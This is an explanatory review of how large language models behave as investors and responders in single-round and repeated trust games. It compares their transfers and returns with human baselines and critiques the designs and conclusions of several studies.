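# Language Models as Investors and Responders in Repeated Trust Games, and How Prompts Change Their Cooperation

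## The trust game, what theory predicts and what people do

The trust game is an economic experiment in which one player decides how much money to send to another, with no guarantee of getting any of it back. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced it as the "investment game" in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, and economists and psychologists have since run it with tens of thousands of people. More recently, researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, wanted to know whether models could stand in for human subjects in social science. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, were thinking of companies. If AI agents are going to act for people in the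 economy, a firm that switches to a newer model may unknowingly replace a trusting agent with a suspicious one.

A model's choice in the trust game is hard to interpret unless we know what a purely selfish player would do in the same role and what people actually do.

### Rules and payoffs

One player, the investor, starts with $10 and hands over any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and passes it to the second player, the responder, who gives back as much or as little as they like. Suppose the investor sends $6. The responder receives $18 and returns $8. The investor ends with $12, the $4 they kept plus the $8 returned, and the responder ends with $10.

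An investor who sends x and gets back y ends with 10 − x + y, and the responder ends with 3x − y. *Information exchange in laboratory markets* (Hoffmann, Kittel and Larsen, 2020) uses these payoffs. Berg and colleagues also gave the responder $10 at the start, which would raise the responder's total in the example to $20. According to Johnson and Mislin's working paper *Cultures of Kindness*, which pools 84 replications of the game, many later experimenters left that money out, presumably to save costs.

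Each dollar sent adds two dollars to what the pair owns together, so a full transfer turns $10 into $30. But the responder alone decides how to divide the tripled money. Researchers therefore treat the transfer, meaning the share of the investor's money that the investor hands over, as a measure of trust, and the return share, the part of the available money that the responder gives back, as a measure of trustworthiness. (Other names for the investor are sender and trustor; for the responder, receiver, trustee and banker.)

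### Why selfish players send nothing

If both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other, we can work out what they will do by backward induction, starting with the last decision and reasoning towards the first.

The responder moves last. Every dollar they return is a dollar lost, and nothing happens afterwards that could reward or punish them, so they keep everything. The investor can foresee this, so their best choice is to send nothing. Both players finish worse off than in the example above, where the investor made $2 and the responder $10, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

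In theory, playing more rounds does not lead to cooperation if the players know how many there will be. In the last of ten rounds, the responder has no later rounds to consider and keeps everything, so the investor sends nothing. Because the investor will send nothing in round ten whatever happens, the responder gains nothing by returning money in round nine. The responder therefore keeps everything in that round too, and the investor again sends nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this result the subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing their plan at any point in the game, given the other's plan.

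The argument for sending nothing assumes that the responder is selfish and that the investor is sure of it. Many experiments with language models drop that assumption because the responder is a program that follows a fixed rule. Li and colleagues, for instance, let models invest for ten rounds with a program that always returned the same percentage of the tripled money. If the program returns half, an investor who sends all $10 gets $15 back every time, including in round ten. Sending nothing then doesn't maximise profit, but an investor can find that out only by sending something and seeing what comes back.

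### When cooperation can last

The prediction changes when the players don't know which round is the last. Let d be the probability that another round follows the current one. Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014), in *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, set out the standard theory for games with no known last round. Applied to the trust game, the theory has the responder weigh what they gain by cheating now against what they lose later.

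Let the investor send x in each round, let the experimenter multiply it by m, and let the responder return a share r of the multiplied amount. The investor gives up x and gets back rmx. Sending therefore pays, or at least costs nothing, if

r ≥ 1/m.

When the experimenter triples the money the investor sends, the investor breaks even if the responder returns one third of the tripled amount. Li and colleagues quote reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1 finds the same threshold by differentiating the investor's payoff.

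For the responder, suppose the investor follows what game theorists call a trigger strategy: keep sending x as long as the responder has always returned the share r, and after the first failure never send anything again. A responder who keeps everything gets mx once and then nothing. A responder who returns the agreed share keeps (1 − r)mx in this round, the same again with probability d, again with probability d², and so on. That series adds up to (1 − r)mx / (1 − d). Returning is at least as good as keeping everything if

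(1 − r)mx / (1 − d) ≥ mx, which simplifies to d ≥ r.

The stake x drops out, and so does any starting money of the responder's, since they have it in either case.

Cooperation can therefore last if some r lies between 1/m and d, which requires d to be at least 1/m. When money is tripled, the chance of another round must be at least one third. This is easy to satisfy, since a game with d of one third lasts only one and a half rounds on average. One version of Li and colleagues' prompt mentions a 10% chance that the game ends. If that chance applies after every round, d is 0.9 and any return share from one third up to 90% is sustainable. The required d rises with the share the investor asks for. The responder in the opening example, who returned $8 out of $18, or 44%, needs a d of at least 0.44.

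The trigger strategy is the harshest punishment available to the investor, so the condition gives the lowest d at which cooperation is possible, and a more forgiving investor needs a higher d. Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. Sending nothing and returning nothing remains an equilibrium for every value of d, because an investor who expects nothing back has no reason to send anything. Which equilibrium a pair reaches seems to depend on what they believe about each other. *The Causal Effect of Trust* (Netzer and colleagues, 2018) studied a related repeated game with several equilibria and found that people settled on the efficient one when the first movers believed their partners to be trustworthy, and on an inefficient one when they did not.

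### How people play

People send and return more money than the selfish equilibrium predicts. In the original experiment, 32 pairs played a single round, with each person's choice hidden even from the experimenters. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, an online handbook entry on the study, 30 of the 32 investors sent something, and the average was $5.16. Five sent the whole $10. Of the 28 responders whose investors sent more than $1, 12 returned nothing or $1, and another 12 returned more than the investor had sent. On average, investors got back 50 cents less than they had sent.

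Berg and colleagues then ran the game with new pairs who first saw a summary of those results, including the investors who had been cheated. The average transfer hardly changed, at $5.36, but the average return rose to $6.46, so investors now made a profit on average. The evidence for that rise is weak, because the difference in returns was significant only at the 10% level.

The usual human baseline comes from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), a meta-analysis of 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent 50% of their money and responders returned 37% of the multiplied amount. At a multiplier of three, investors got back about $1.11 for each dollar they sent, a gain of about 11 cents. Colin Camerer's 2003 survey of the field, quoted in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006), had already put the average net return to trusting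 at around zero.

These averages vary widely across studies. In the 84 replications of the working paper, the mean transfer ranged from 31% to 76%, and differences in experimental procedure accounted for about 40% of the variance in transfers and 30% of the variance in returns. Some of those procedures also appear in work on language models. *Trust games* reports that people send less when the partner is simulated and return less when they play both roles. A model that faces a program or plays both roles is therefore in a somewhat different situation from the one that produced the 50% and 37% averages.

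*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best recent figures, from games played by 7,236 people in samples representative of six rich countries. Investors sent 60% of their money on average, and only 5% of investors sent nothing. The study also casts some doubt on what the transfer measures. The best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in a separate task where they could expect nothing back, which predicted more than the return they expected in the game. Only about 44% of transfers were strictly consistent with self-interest. Transfers were also only weakly correlated (0.13) with survey answers about whether most people can be trusted. The game therefore seems to be only a rough guide to a person's general trust, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be a better guide for a model.

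Later meta-analyses are narrower. *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness* finds that men send slightly more than women, with no reliable difference in how much they return. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* covers 68 studies and more than 8,000 people playing repeatedly with the same partners. How often the partner had reciprocated was by far the strongest influence on how people learned to trust. Repetition alone had much less effect. In the five-round games of *Prosocial Behavior and Subjective Insecurity in Violent Contexts*, transfers averaged 46% and declined slightly, but the trend was too weak to support a conclusion. Xie and colleagues compare their models with human data from a repeated game of this kind. Reputation also increased trust when Hoffmann and colleagues let investors tell each other for free how responders had behaved, but even a small charge for passing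 on this information eliminated most of the sharing.

The little evidence here suggests that people's transfers stay fairly steady when the wording changes. Ortmann and colleagues repeated the original experiment in 2000, adding graphs to the summary of earlier play for some participants and a questionnaire meant to prompt strategic thinking for others. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015) note in *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies* that the amounts invested held up. These changes were mild, though, and none recast the game as a different kind of situation, as the more drastic rewordings in language-model studies do.

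### One return, three percentages

Anyone comparing studies has to check which amount the return share is based on. The $8 that the responder returned on a $6 transfer is 133% of the amount sent, 44% of the tripled amount and, if the responder also started with $10, 29% of everything they had.

All of these denominators are in use. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* puts the return in the 1995 experiment at about 90% of the amount sent, or roughly 30% of the tripled amount. Kovacs and colleagues report an average return of 34% and describe it as similar to the 37% in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, but their 34% is a share of the tripled amount plus the responder's own 10 units. When asked about a transfer of 5 units, their responders returned 37% of the 25 units available, a little over 9 units, which is about 62% of the tripled 15. Measured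 as a share of the tripled amount, as in the meta-analysis, these responders were much more generous than the usual subject, perhaps partly because they could also give from their own starting money. The violent-contexts study, where responders could do the same, found a similar return of 64% of the tripled amount.

### Two related games

Many studies of language models use two other games alongside or instead of the trust game. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who makes no decision. Since the first player cannot get anything back, researchers usually take the gift as a measure of generosity or a sense of fairness.

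Kovacs and colleagues found that people gave an average of 4.3 units out of 10 in the dictator game, well above the 28% in an earlier meta-analysis that *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability* cites. They warn that gifts depend on social norms and on how the experimenter frames the choice. The dictator game is most useful as a control, because if the experimenter triples the gift, it differs from the trust game only in that the second player cannot return anything. In human data that Xie and colleagues cite, people sent $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in this version of the dictator game. The $2.4 gap is a fair estimate of how much more people send because they hope for a return.

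In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

The reasoning about the last round also applies to the trust game, so selfish players defect throughout a game of known length but can sustain cooperation in an open-ended one. The main difference is that the investor moves first and only the responder can betray the other player. An experimenter can therefore observe willingness to risk betrayal separately from willingness to betray.

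### Putting a language model in the game

A language model takes in and produces text, so the whole game has to fit into the prompt. Li and colleagues used a typical prompt. It starts by describing what kind of assistant the model is (helpful, profit-maximising or risk-seeking), then gives rules that closely follow the instructions Berg and colleagues gave their human subjects, the number of rounds, and a summary of earlier play. The model answers with an amount, a program calculates the payoffs, which involve no real money, and the next prompt contains the updated summary. Because the researchers cleared the conversation after every round, the model's only information about earlier play was this summary, which consisted of the average amount it had sent and the average amount it had got back.

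The same prompt can produce different answers because a model draws each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, while higher values give more variety. Researchers therefore run each prompt many times and report an average or a distribution. Li and colleagues kept the default temperature, and Xie and colleagues set it to 1.

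Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of different people. To get closer to a human sample, Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and ran the game once for each. The spread of their results therefore partly reflects the personas GPT-4 invented. They also checked whether each model could follow the rules by counting how many answers stayed within the $10 available. Most models passed easily, but the smallest Llama model did not.

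A model can pass that check and still play a different game from the one the experimenter intended. Li and colleagues' prompt says the player is "randomly matched" with a partner, and later specifies ten rounds with that same partner. Some of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning they print takes the first phrase to mean that every round probably brings a new partner. At the start of ten rounds, OpenAI's o3-mini describes the situation as a "one-shot game" and sends nothing. Sending nothing is the textbook choice for a selfish player in a single round, so a low transfer can come from misreading how long the partnership lasts as easily as from distrust.

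High transfers by a model are also hard to compare with human ones, because the model can draw on published trust game results that few human subjects know. In one printed passage, DeepSeek-R1 states that investors in trust game experiments often send about half and that responders return perhaps a third to a half of the tripled money, and it uses those figures to conclude that sending all $10 is worth the risk.

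## Single-round experiments: how much models send and how much they return

Several later studies of language models in the trust game borrow their design from Xie and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003, Meta's Llama 2, and the open Vicuna models. In each run, the researchers gave the model one of 53 personas, such as a 28-year-old software engineer in New York or a police officer in Los Angeles, and told it to forget it was an AI and answer as that person. They then briefly described the standard $10 game with an anonymous partner. Before naming an amount, the model had to write down the persona's beliefs, desires and intentions.

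These models all date from 2022 or 2023 and are now obsolete, so the amounts they sent are mainly of historical interest. The design is still in use, for instance in *Social Priors* (2026), which tested fine-tuned models on an adapted version of the task.

GPT-4's personas sent $6.9 on average, compared with $5.97 for people. Vicuna-7b sent the most of any model and GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 the least. Most personas in the two larger Llama 2 models sent similar amounts, while the amounts Vicuna-7b's personas sent varied more, as people's do.

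Xie and colleagues point to the written reasoning as evidence that the amounts were not random. One GPT-4 persona wrote of a strong belief in human goodness and sent $10, while another wrote that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. This is weak evidence, because the model chose the amount after writing the reasoning, and a model's next words tend to fit the ones before them.

In a harder test, *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) asked two Llama 3.1 models and Google's Gemma 2 how much people of different ages, education levels or personalities would send. It then had each model play 50 personas and compared the predicted and actual rankings. The median correlation was 0.83 for Gemma 2, 0.50 for the larger Llama and zero for the smaller one. All three models correctly predicted how personas would rank by openness to experience,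 but misjudged by more than 50 percentage points how much of the variation in transfers openness would explain. A model's predictions about a persona are therefore an unreliable guide to how much that persona will send.

### Subtracting the gift

A high transfer can come from expecting money back or from wanting to give money away. To separate these motives, Xie and colleagues also ran the dictator game with a tripled gift, following a method the economist James Cox used with people in 2004.

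Subtracting the gift from the trust-game transfer should remove the effects of generosity, a sense of fairness and any wish to maximize the total, leaving only the part that depends on expecting a return.

People sent $6.0 in the trust game and 40% less ($2.4) in the dictator game, where the recipient can't return anything. GPT-4 sent $6.9 in the trust game and 9% less ($0.6) in the dictator game. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do, because the difference has the same direction and is borderline significant (p = 0.05). But it is only a quarter as large as the difference for people. On these numbers, GPT-4's high transfer was mostly giving, and calling it trust is misleading.

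The other models don't show the human pattern convincingly either. The test found no significant difference for the three Vicuna models or GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 (p = 0.33 to 0.50). Llama2-13b's difference was significant (p = 0.03), but Xie and colleagues say it lacks the human pattern, so it presumably sent more when nothing could be returned.

The dictator prompt could make the difference between what GPT-4 sends in the trust game and what it gives in the dictator game too small. The prompt leaves out the sentence about the partner returning money but doesn't say that the partner can't return any. A model trained on descriptions of the trust game might respond as if the partner could, and so give more than it otherwise would.

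The dictator prompt in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids that flaw by stating that the other participant cannot send anything back. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sent notably more in the trust game than in the dictator game. But the prompts also include a sample answer, which is $5 in the trust game and $3 in the dictator game. A model that copied the samples would produce a difference of $2, close to the human figure.

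Even with a perfect prompt, the subtraction works only if players can send more in the trust game than they would give away anyway. A player who would give away all $10 can't send any more, so the difference would be zero however much they expected back.

Generosity could also explain another of Xie and colleagues' results. They offered each persona a choice between a sure $5 and a 46% chance of $10. In one version the outcome depended on chance, and in the other on whether a partner repaid the player's trust. The risky option is worth $4.60 on average, so a profit-maximiser would take the $5 in both versions. Among people, 29% took the gamble and 54% trusted the partner. For GPT-4 the figures were 21% and 72%. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a preference for trusting people over relying on chance. However, trusting gives the partner $10 or $20 and refusing leaves the partner with nothing,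 so wanting the partner to have some money would be enough to explain the result.

### Describing the partner and ordering trust

Most of the models sent more to a partner described as human than to one described as a language model. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent $0.40 more than usual to a human and $0.84 less than usual to a language model. But the prompts differed in other ways too. For the human partner, Xie and colleagues added "The other player is a real person" to the persona. For the language model, they rewrote the game description and called the partner "it" and "a complicated LLM", and the word "complicated" alone might make a player wary.

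The test of the partner's gender is better controlled, because only the word "male" or "female" changes. GPT-4 sent $0.55 more than usual to a female player and $0.21 less than usual to a male one.

To test direct orders, Xie and colleagues added either "you need to trust the other player" or "you must not trust the other player" to the persona. Most models obeyed only the order not to trust, which lowered text-davinci-003's transfer by $1.26. GPT-4 was one of the few that sent more when told to trust and less when told not to. Xie and colleagues conclude that a model's trust is easier to undermine than to increase, though the wording may also have contributed, since "must not" is a firmer order than "need to". Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its transfer by only $0.02.

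### Seven rounds of self-play

Xie and colleagues also ran the game for seven rounds, with the same model playing both roles under different personas. There were 16 pairs for GPT-4 and 16 for GPT-3.5. They looked for three patterns that they had found in human data:

- the responder usually returns more than the investor sent;
- the return share, measured against the tripled amount, changes by less than 10% from round to round, except in the last;
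- the amounts do not fluctuate often.

The patterns appeared in 14, 14 and all 16 of the GPT-4 pairs, and in 10, 9 and 7 of the GPT-3.5 pairs.

This test is easy to pass, since a simple program that always sent $5 and returned half of the tripled money would show all three patterns. One GPT-4 pair came close to doing this. Its investor sent $7 in the third round and $8 in the fourth, and the responder returned exactly half both times.

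The prompt doesn't give the number of rounds, so these games can't show whether the models would stop cooperating near a known end. Guan and colleagues did announce seven rounds. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, average transfers and returns both rose steadily over the game, whereas theory predicts that cooperation between selfish players will break down. Neither study made a responder cheat, so the results provide little evidence about how an investor reacts to betrayal.

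### What models expect responders to return

Xie and colleagues concentrated on the investor. For the responder, the broadest single-round evidence comes from Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, who tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They wanted each model's prior, meaning the return share it expects before seeing any evidence. Rather than ask for it directly, they used a method called iterated in-context learning:

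1. Pick a starting return share, for example 0.9.
2. Generate five exchanges in which investors send $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so that responders receive $3, $9, $15, $21 and $27. For each dollar received, a computer flips a weighted coin that returns the dollar with probability 0.9.
3. Give the model these five exchanges and ask what fraction of 100 tokens the next responder will return.
4. Use the answer as the new return share and go back to step 2.

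Yan and colleagues ran 30 chains from each of nine starting values (0.1 to 0.9), or 270 chains per model. They repeated the loop 30 times in each chain.

The chains forget where they started because each batch contains only $75 of evidence. Suppose the model reasons as if it had already seen α dollars returned and β dollars kept. Its prior mean is then α / (α + β). After a batch in which responders return S of the $75, its estimate becomes

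(α + S) / (α + β + 75).

If the current return share is r, S averages 75r, so each step multiplies the expected distance from the prior mean by 75 / (75 + α + β). A prior with the mean and spread of Yan and colleagues' human data would have α + β of about 17, which gives a factor of about 0.82. After 20 steps, less than 2% of the original distance would remain. The models' chains typically settled within 20 steps.

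The centre of the settled distribution is more reliable than its width. In theory, the chains reproduce the whole prior only if each answer is like a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If the model instead reports the average of those beliefs, the centre stays the same but the distribution becomes too narrow. For the human-like prior above, the settled distribution would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 instead of 0.11.

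OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, which has a mean of 37% of the multiplied money. GPT-4.1's divergence was 0.130, where zero is a perfect match. Responses from GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast fell below the human mean. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each produced a distribution with two separate peaks. How closely a model matched the human distribution was not significantly related to how well it followed instructions or how highly users rated it.

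The human distribution comes from Johnson and Mislin, and its standard deviation of 0.114 seems to describe how average returns vary between experiments. Individuals vary far more. In the original 1995 experiment, for example, many responders returned almost nothing. GPT-4.1 therefore probably matches the average return in a typical experiment, but this is much weaker evidence that it matches the range of individual responders.

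### Predicting returns and making them

The prompt's wording makes the same concern more serious. Yan and colleagues ask the model to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher studying a game between "Player A" and "Player B", and to predict what Player B will do. The model has no partner and neither receives nor returns money. A selfish person who knows the literature could predict 37% and still keep everything when playing. The prior therefore measures what the model expects of responders, and we need separate evidence that the model would return a similar share itself.

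Yan and colleagues tested how well different priors predict GPT-4.1's returns as the responder. GPT-4.1 played after seeing one earlier exchange, and they predicted its returns by combining that exchange with one of three priors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.161 with a uniform prior, which treats every return share as equally likely. It was 0.127 with the human prior and 0.119 with GPT-4.1's own elicited prior, so the elicited prior helped barely more than the human one. The correlation between predicted and actual returns also rose only from 0.79 with the uniform prior to 0.82 with the elicited one, so most of the predictive accuracy came from the exchange that GPT-4.1 had just seen. The comparison covers only GPT-4.1, which already had the most human-like prior.

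GPT-4.1's predictions also depended heavily on how the investor was described. For an investor described as neither warm nor competent, the fitted return share was 18%. Competence alone raised it to 20%, warmth alone to about 35%, and both together to about 45%. GPT-4.1 was again predicting what a responder would do, and its predictions may simply reflect stereotypes about whom people treat well.

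### Newer models as players

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested another 20 models, including some from mid-2026, and this time the prompt put the model in the game. Its human data come from MobLab, a platform where tens of thousands of people have played economic games. The investor has $100 to invest. The responder learns that the investor has sent $50, which has tripled to $150, and decides how much to return. Neither prompt includes a persona.

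Huang and colleagues convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 100, then score each model by how far, on average, its answers would have to move to match the human distribution. A score of zero is a perfect match. For example, if people's transfers were spread evenly between $0 and $100, a model that always answered $50 would score 25.

| Model | Distance from people as investor | Distance from people as responder |
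|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 57.8 | 22.8 |
| Socrates-Llama3-8B-SFT | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The small model in the last row came closest to people in both roles. Its developers had fine-tuned it on social-science data, which trained it to imitate people. Among the general-purpose models, only GPT-5.6 Terra came close to people as an investor. Gemini 3.1 Flash's high score suggests that almost all its answers lay near one end of the scale, though the score doesn't show which end.

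GPT-4.1 predicted human returns better than any other model in Yan and colleagues' study, but its own choices as an investor were less like people's than those of every other model here except Gemini 3.1 Flash. As a responder it was unremarkable. The comparison is loose because the two studies use different human data and different measures, but the results are what we would expect if predicting other people's choices and making one's own are separate abilities.

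The investor and responder scores aren't directly comparable either. The responder's prompt states that each player's goal is to earn more, while the investor's prompt states no goal. A model might therefore return little because it is following the prompt, and a difference between the roles might come from this one sentence.

### A starting level with too little variety

A single round measures what the model sends or returns before its partner has done anything to earn or lose its trust. It cannot measure how the model reacts to being cheated or repaid, which could matter much more than these initial amounts, as it does for people.

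One result in *BehaviorBench* suggests that earlier rounds can quickly outweigh a model's first-round tendency. Huang and colleagues also gave models the record of a human investor's previous rounds, including the partner's choices, and asked for the next choice. GPT-4.1's distance from the human distribution fell from 47.1 to 2.3, so its first-round figure alone would have been a very poor guide to its later choices. Much of the drop could come from repeating what the person had sent before, and individual predictions were still off by an average of 21 points out of 100.

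Models' starting levels also vary less than people's. Across nine tasks that include economic games and personality questions, the leading general-purpose models showed only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation found in people. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 93%. Part of the gap comes from the design of the game tasks, where 200 answers come from one model instead of 200 people.

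Most general-purpose models can still describe the variety in human choices that they fail to reproduce when they play. When Huang and colleagues asked directly for the distribution of human choices, Claude Opus 5's average distance across the game tasks fell from 26.7 to 8.9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 21.3 to 5.4. Researchers who want to know how a population would play may therefore get better results by asking a model for a forecast than by having it play hundreds of times. If they do have it play, matching the human average is not enough, because a model could do that by returning about a third every time, without ever keeping everything as many people do.

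## Ten rounds against a programmed partner: profit-maximising, helpful and risk-seeking investors

In February 2025, Li and colleagues tested how six models react when a partner cheats or repays them. Each model invested for ten rounds with a program that always returned nothing, half or all of the tripled money. The prompt described the partner as another person.

The stated goal was a single adjective in the prompt's opening line: helpful, profit-maximising or risk-seeking.

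Four of the six were reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The other two were GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

An investor who knew the partner's rule would send nothing to a partner that returns nothing, and all $10 every round to one that returns half or everything. The models had to risk some money to find out which partner they had.

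### Turning scores into transfers

Li and colleagues score each combination of model, goal and partner by dividing the investor's total earnings by the most an all-knowing investor could have earned. That maximum is $100 with the partner that returns nothing, $150 with the one that returns half and $300 with the one that returns everything.

Let t be the average transfer as a share of the $10. The investor then earns 10 − 10t, 10 + 5t or 10 + 20t dollars per round, depending on the partner. Dividing by the best possible $10, $15 or $30 gives the score:

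- partner returns nothing: 1 − t
- partner returns half: (2 + t) / 3
- partner returns everything: (1 + 2t) / 3

Under the profit goal, o1-mini scored 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33, exactly what an investor who never sends anything would score. Allowing for rounding, the 0.33 means that it sent the most generous partner less than three cents per round on average, and it finished with $100 when it could have had $300.

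Under the risk-seeking goal, o3-mini scored 0, 1.00 and 1.00, the same as an investor who always sends everything. It sent all $10 in each of the ten rounds to a partner that never returned any money, and ended with nothing.

Solving the same formulas for t gives the average transfer behind each score. Each cell in the table below lists the average dollars sent per round to the partners that return 0%, 50% and 100%, in that order. Because the published scores are rounded, these figures could be off by up to about 15 cents.

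| Model | Profit-maximising | Helpful | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 / 7.0 / 6.3 | 0.8 / 9.1 / 8.5 | 4.3 / 9.7 / 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.3 / 7.3 / 7.8 | 0.9 / 8.8 / 8.7 | 2.4 / 9.7 / 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.6 / 4.9 / 4.8 | 3.6 / 4.9 / 5.2 | 5.3 / 6.1 / 6.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 / 4.9 / 5.5 | 1.0 / 5.5 / 6.1 | 4.0 / 8.5 / 8.5 |
| o1-mini | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 6.7 / 6.9 | 8.7 / 9.4 / 9.6 |
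| o3-mini | 0 / 0 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 9.4 / 9.4 | 10 / 10 / 10 |

A model can score well with one partner without having learned anything. Li and colleagues rank o1-mini and o3-mini joint first among profit-maximisers facing the partner that returns nothing, but both models ranked there because they invested with almost no one. Testing whether a model learned requires comparing its transfers across partners. Under the profit goal, DeepSeek-R1 sent ten times as much to the partner that returned half as to the one that returned nothing, while GPT-3.5-turbo sent less than twice as much.

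### The profit goal lowered profits

Total earnings across the three games, which could reach at most $550, give a rough measure of overall success. Under the profit goal, o1-mini earned $300 and o3-mini about $320. The much older GPT-3.5-turbo earned about $394, DeepSeek-R1 $453 and its smaller distilled version $489.

When told to be a helpful assistant, o3-mini earned about $527, the highest total for any model under any goal. The helpful prompt also raised o1-mini's total to about $467 and DeepSeek-R1's to about $508. No model earned clearly more when told to maximise profit than when told to be helpful, and GPT-3.5-turbo earned about the same either way.

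These totals treat the three partners as equally common, which favours investors who trust. But the result doesn't depend much on that assumption. The helpful o3-mini earned $8 less than the profit-maximising version with the partner that returned nothing, and $47 more with the one that returned half. If those were the only two kinds of partner, the helpful version would earn more on average as long as more than about 15% of partners returned half.

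The helpful versions of both OpenAI reasoning models also quickly stopped trusting a bad partner. The helpful o1-mini sent an average of 40 cents per round to the partner that returned nothing. That adds up to $4 over ten rounds, about the size of one moderate first transfer, so the "helpful" prompt probably did not simply make the model generous to everyone.

The "risk-seeking" prompt raised transfers in all cases, even to the partner that returned nothing. In economics, a risk-seeker prefers a gamble to its average value for certain. After several rounds without any return, though, there is little chance of a payoff left to gamble on. In a late round, o3-mini justified sending another $10 by hoping for "a surprise payoff".

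DeepSeek-R1 was more cautious, but less so than its printed reasoning suggests. In that passage, it has sent $10 and got nothing back. It considers a smaller test, then decides to send nothing. If it had stopped sending after the first round in every run, its average transfer would have been $1 per round. The average was $4.30, so it must often have kept sending for several more rounds.

### How the models explained their choices

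Under the profit goal, DeepSeek-R1 and the OpenAI reasoning models often start by arguing that a profit-maximising partner would keep everything, so the investor should send nothing. DeepSeek-R1 then tends to question this conclusion. In one passage it proposes to "test the waters" with a small transfer and send more if the partner returns some of it. In a later round, after sending $2 on average and getting $6 back, it works out that sending x earns 10 + 2x, and sends all $10.

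In the o1-mini passages, the model doesn't reason past the first conclusion. At the start, it keeps the $10 because it can't predict what the partner will return. Later it notes that it has sent $0 and received $0, and infers that transferring money brings no benefit. That inference is mistaken because an investor who has sent nothing gets nothing back from any partner, so the record contains no information about this one.

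Li and colleagues conclude that o1-mini and o3-mini conflate maximising profit with "myopic self-interest", while DeepSeek's models plan ahead and show early signs of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. They also found no evidence that OpenAI's models in general could balance short-run goals against the longer-term gains from trust.

That goes too far, because GPT-4o-mini is also an OpenAI model. Under the profit goal, it sent 60 cents to the partner that returned nothing and about $5 to the other two. Its investments in the good partners were cautious, but clearly larger than those in the bad one.

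The evidence that DeepSeek-R1 plans ahead is also weaker than it appears from the transcripts. The researchers cleared the conversation after each round, so a plan made in round one was no longer available in round two. Even if the model had kept its plan, what a model expects to do several rounds ahead may not match what it later does. Mannekote and colleagues asked models to forecast their own transfers to partners with fixed strategies, and accuracy tended to fall as the forecasts reached further ahead.

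An investor doesn't need theory of mind to do well here either, because the partner has no intentions and the investor only has to notice what fraction comes back. DeepSeek-R1's later-round passage discusses at length why anyone would return everything. It considers a mistake, a signal and a long-term strategy, settles on none of them, and then assumes that the pattern will continue.

The written reasoning is also hard to compare because the DeepSeek text is the model's long chain of thought, while the OpenAI text is a short explanation that accompanies the answer. OpenAI didn't show users the full reasoning of these models. If a three-sentence explanation doesn't mention future rounds, that is only weak evidence that the model never considered them.

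### Is it short-sightedness?

These models may have refused to invest because they confuse profit with short-term profit, but any of three features of the experiment might explain the refusal instead. The experiment cleared the conversation each round, summarised past play as averages, and used a prompt that some models read as describing a one-shot game.

The averages are the easiest to rule out. When a partner always returns the same percentage, the average amount returned divided by the average amount sent is 1.5 for the partner that returns half and 3 for the one that returns everything, whatever the investor sent in each round. One positive transfer is therefore enough to reveal the partner's rule. (A few printed passages also mention amounts from the latest round, so the models may have seen slightly more than the published prompt template shows.)

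Clearing the conversation can't be the whole explanation either, because the helpful o1-mini had the same resets and the same kind of summary, yet it cut off the bad partner while sending almost $7 a round to the good ones.

But the resets could keep an investor who sends nothing in round one from ever sending anything. It faces nearly the same decision in round two, with no new information and no memory of any plan to try something else. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of trying a transfer each time it faces this empty record. About 3% of its games will end without a transfer, compared with about 90% if the chance is 1%. A modest difference in willingness to try could therefore produce a large difference in scores. The average of $1.00 that o3-mini sent to the most generous partner under the profit goal might come from a few games in which it sent money.

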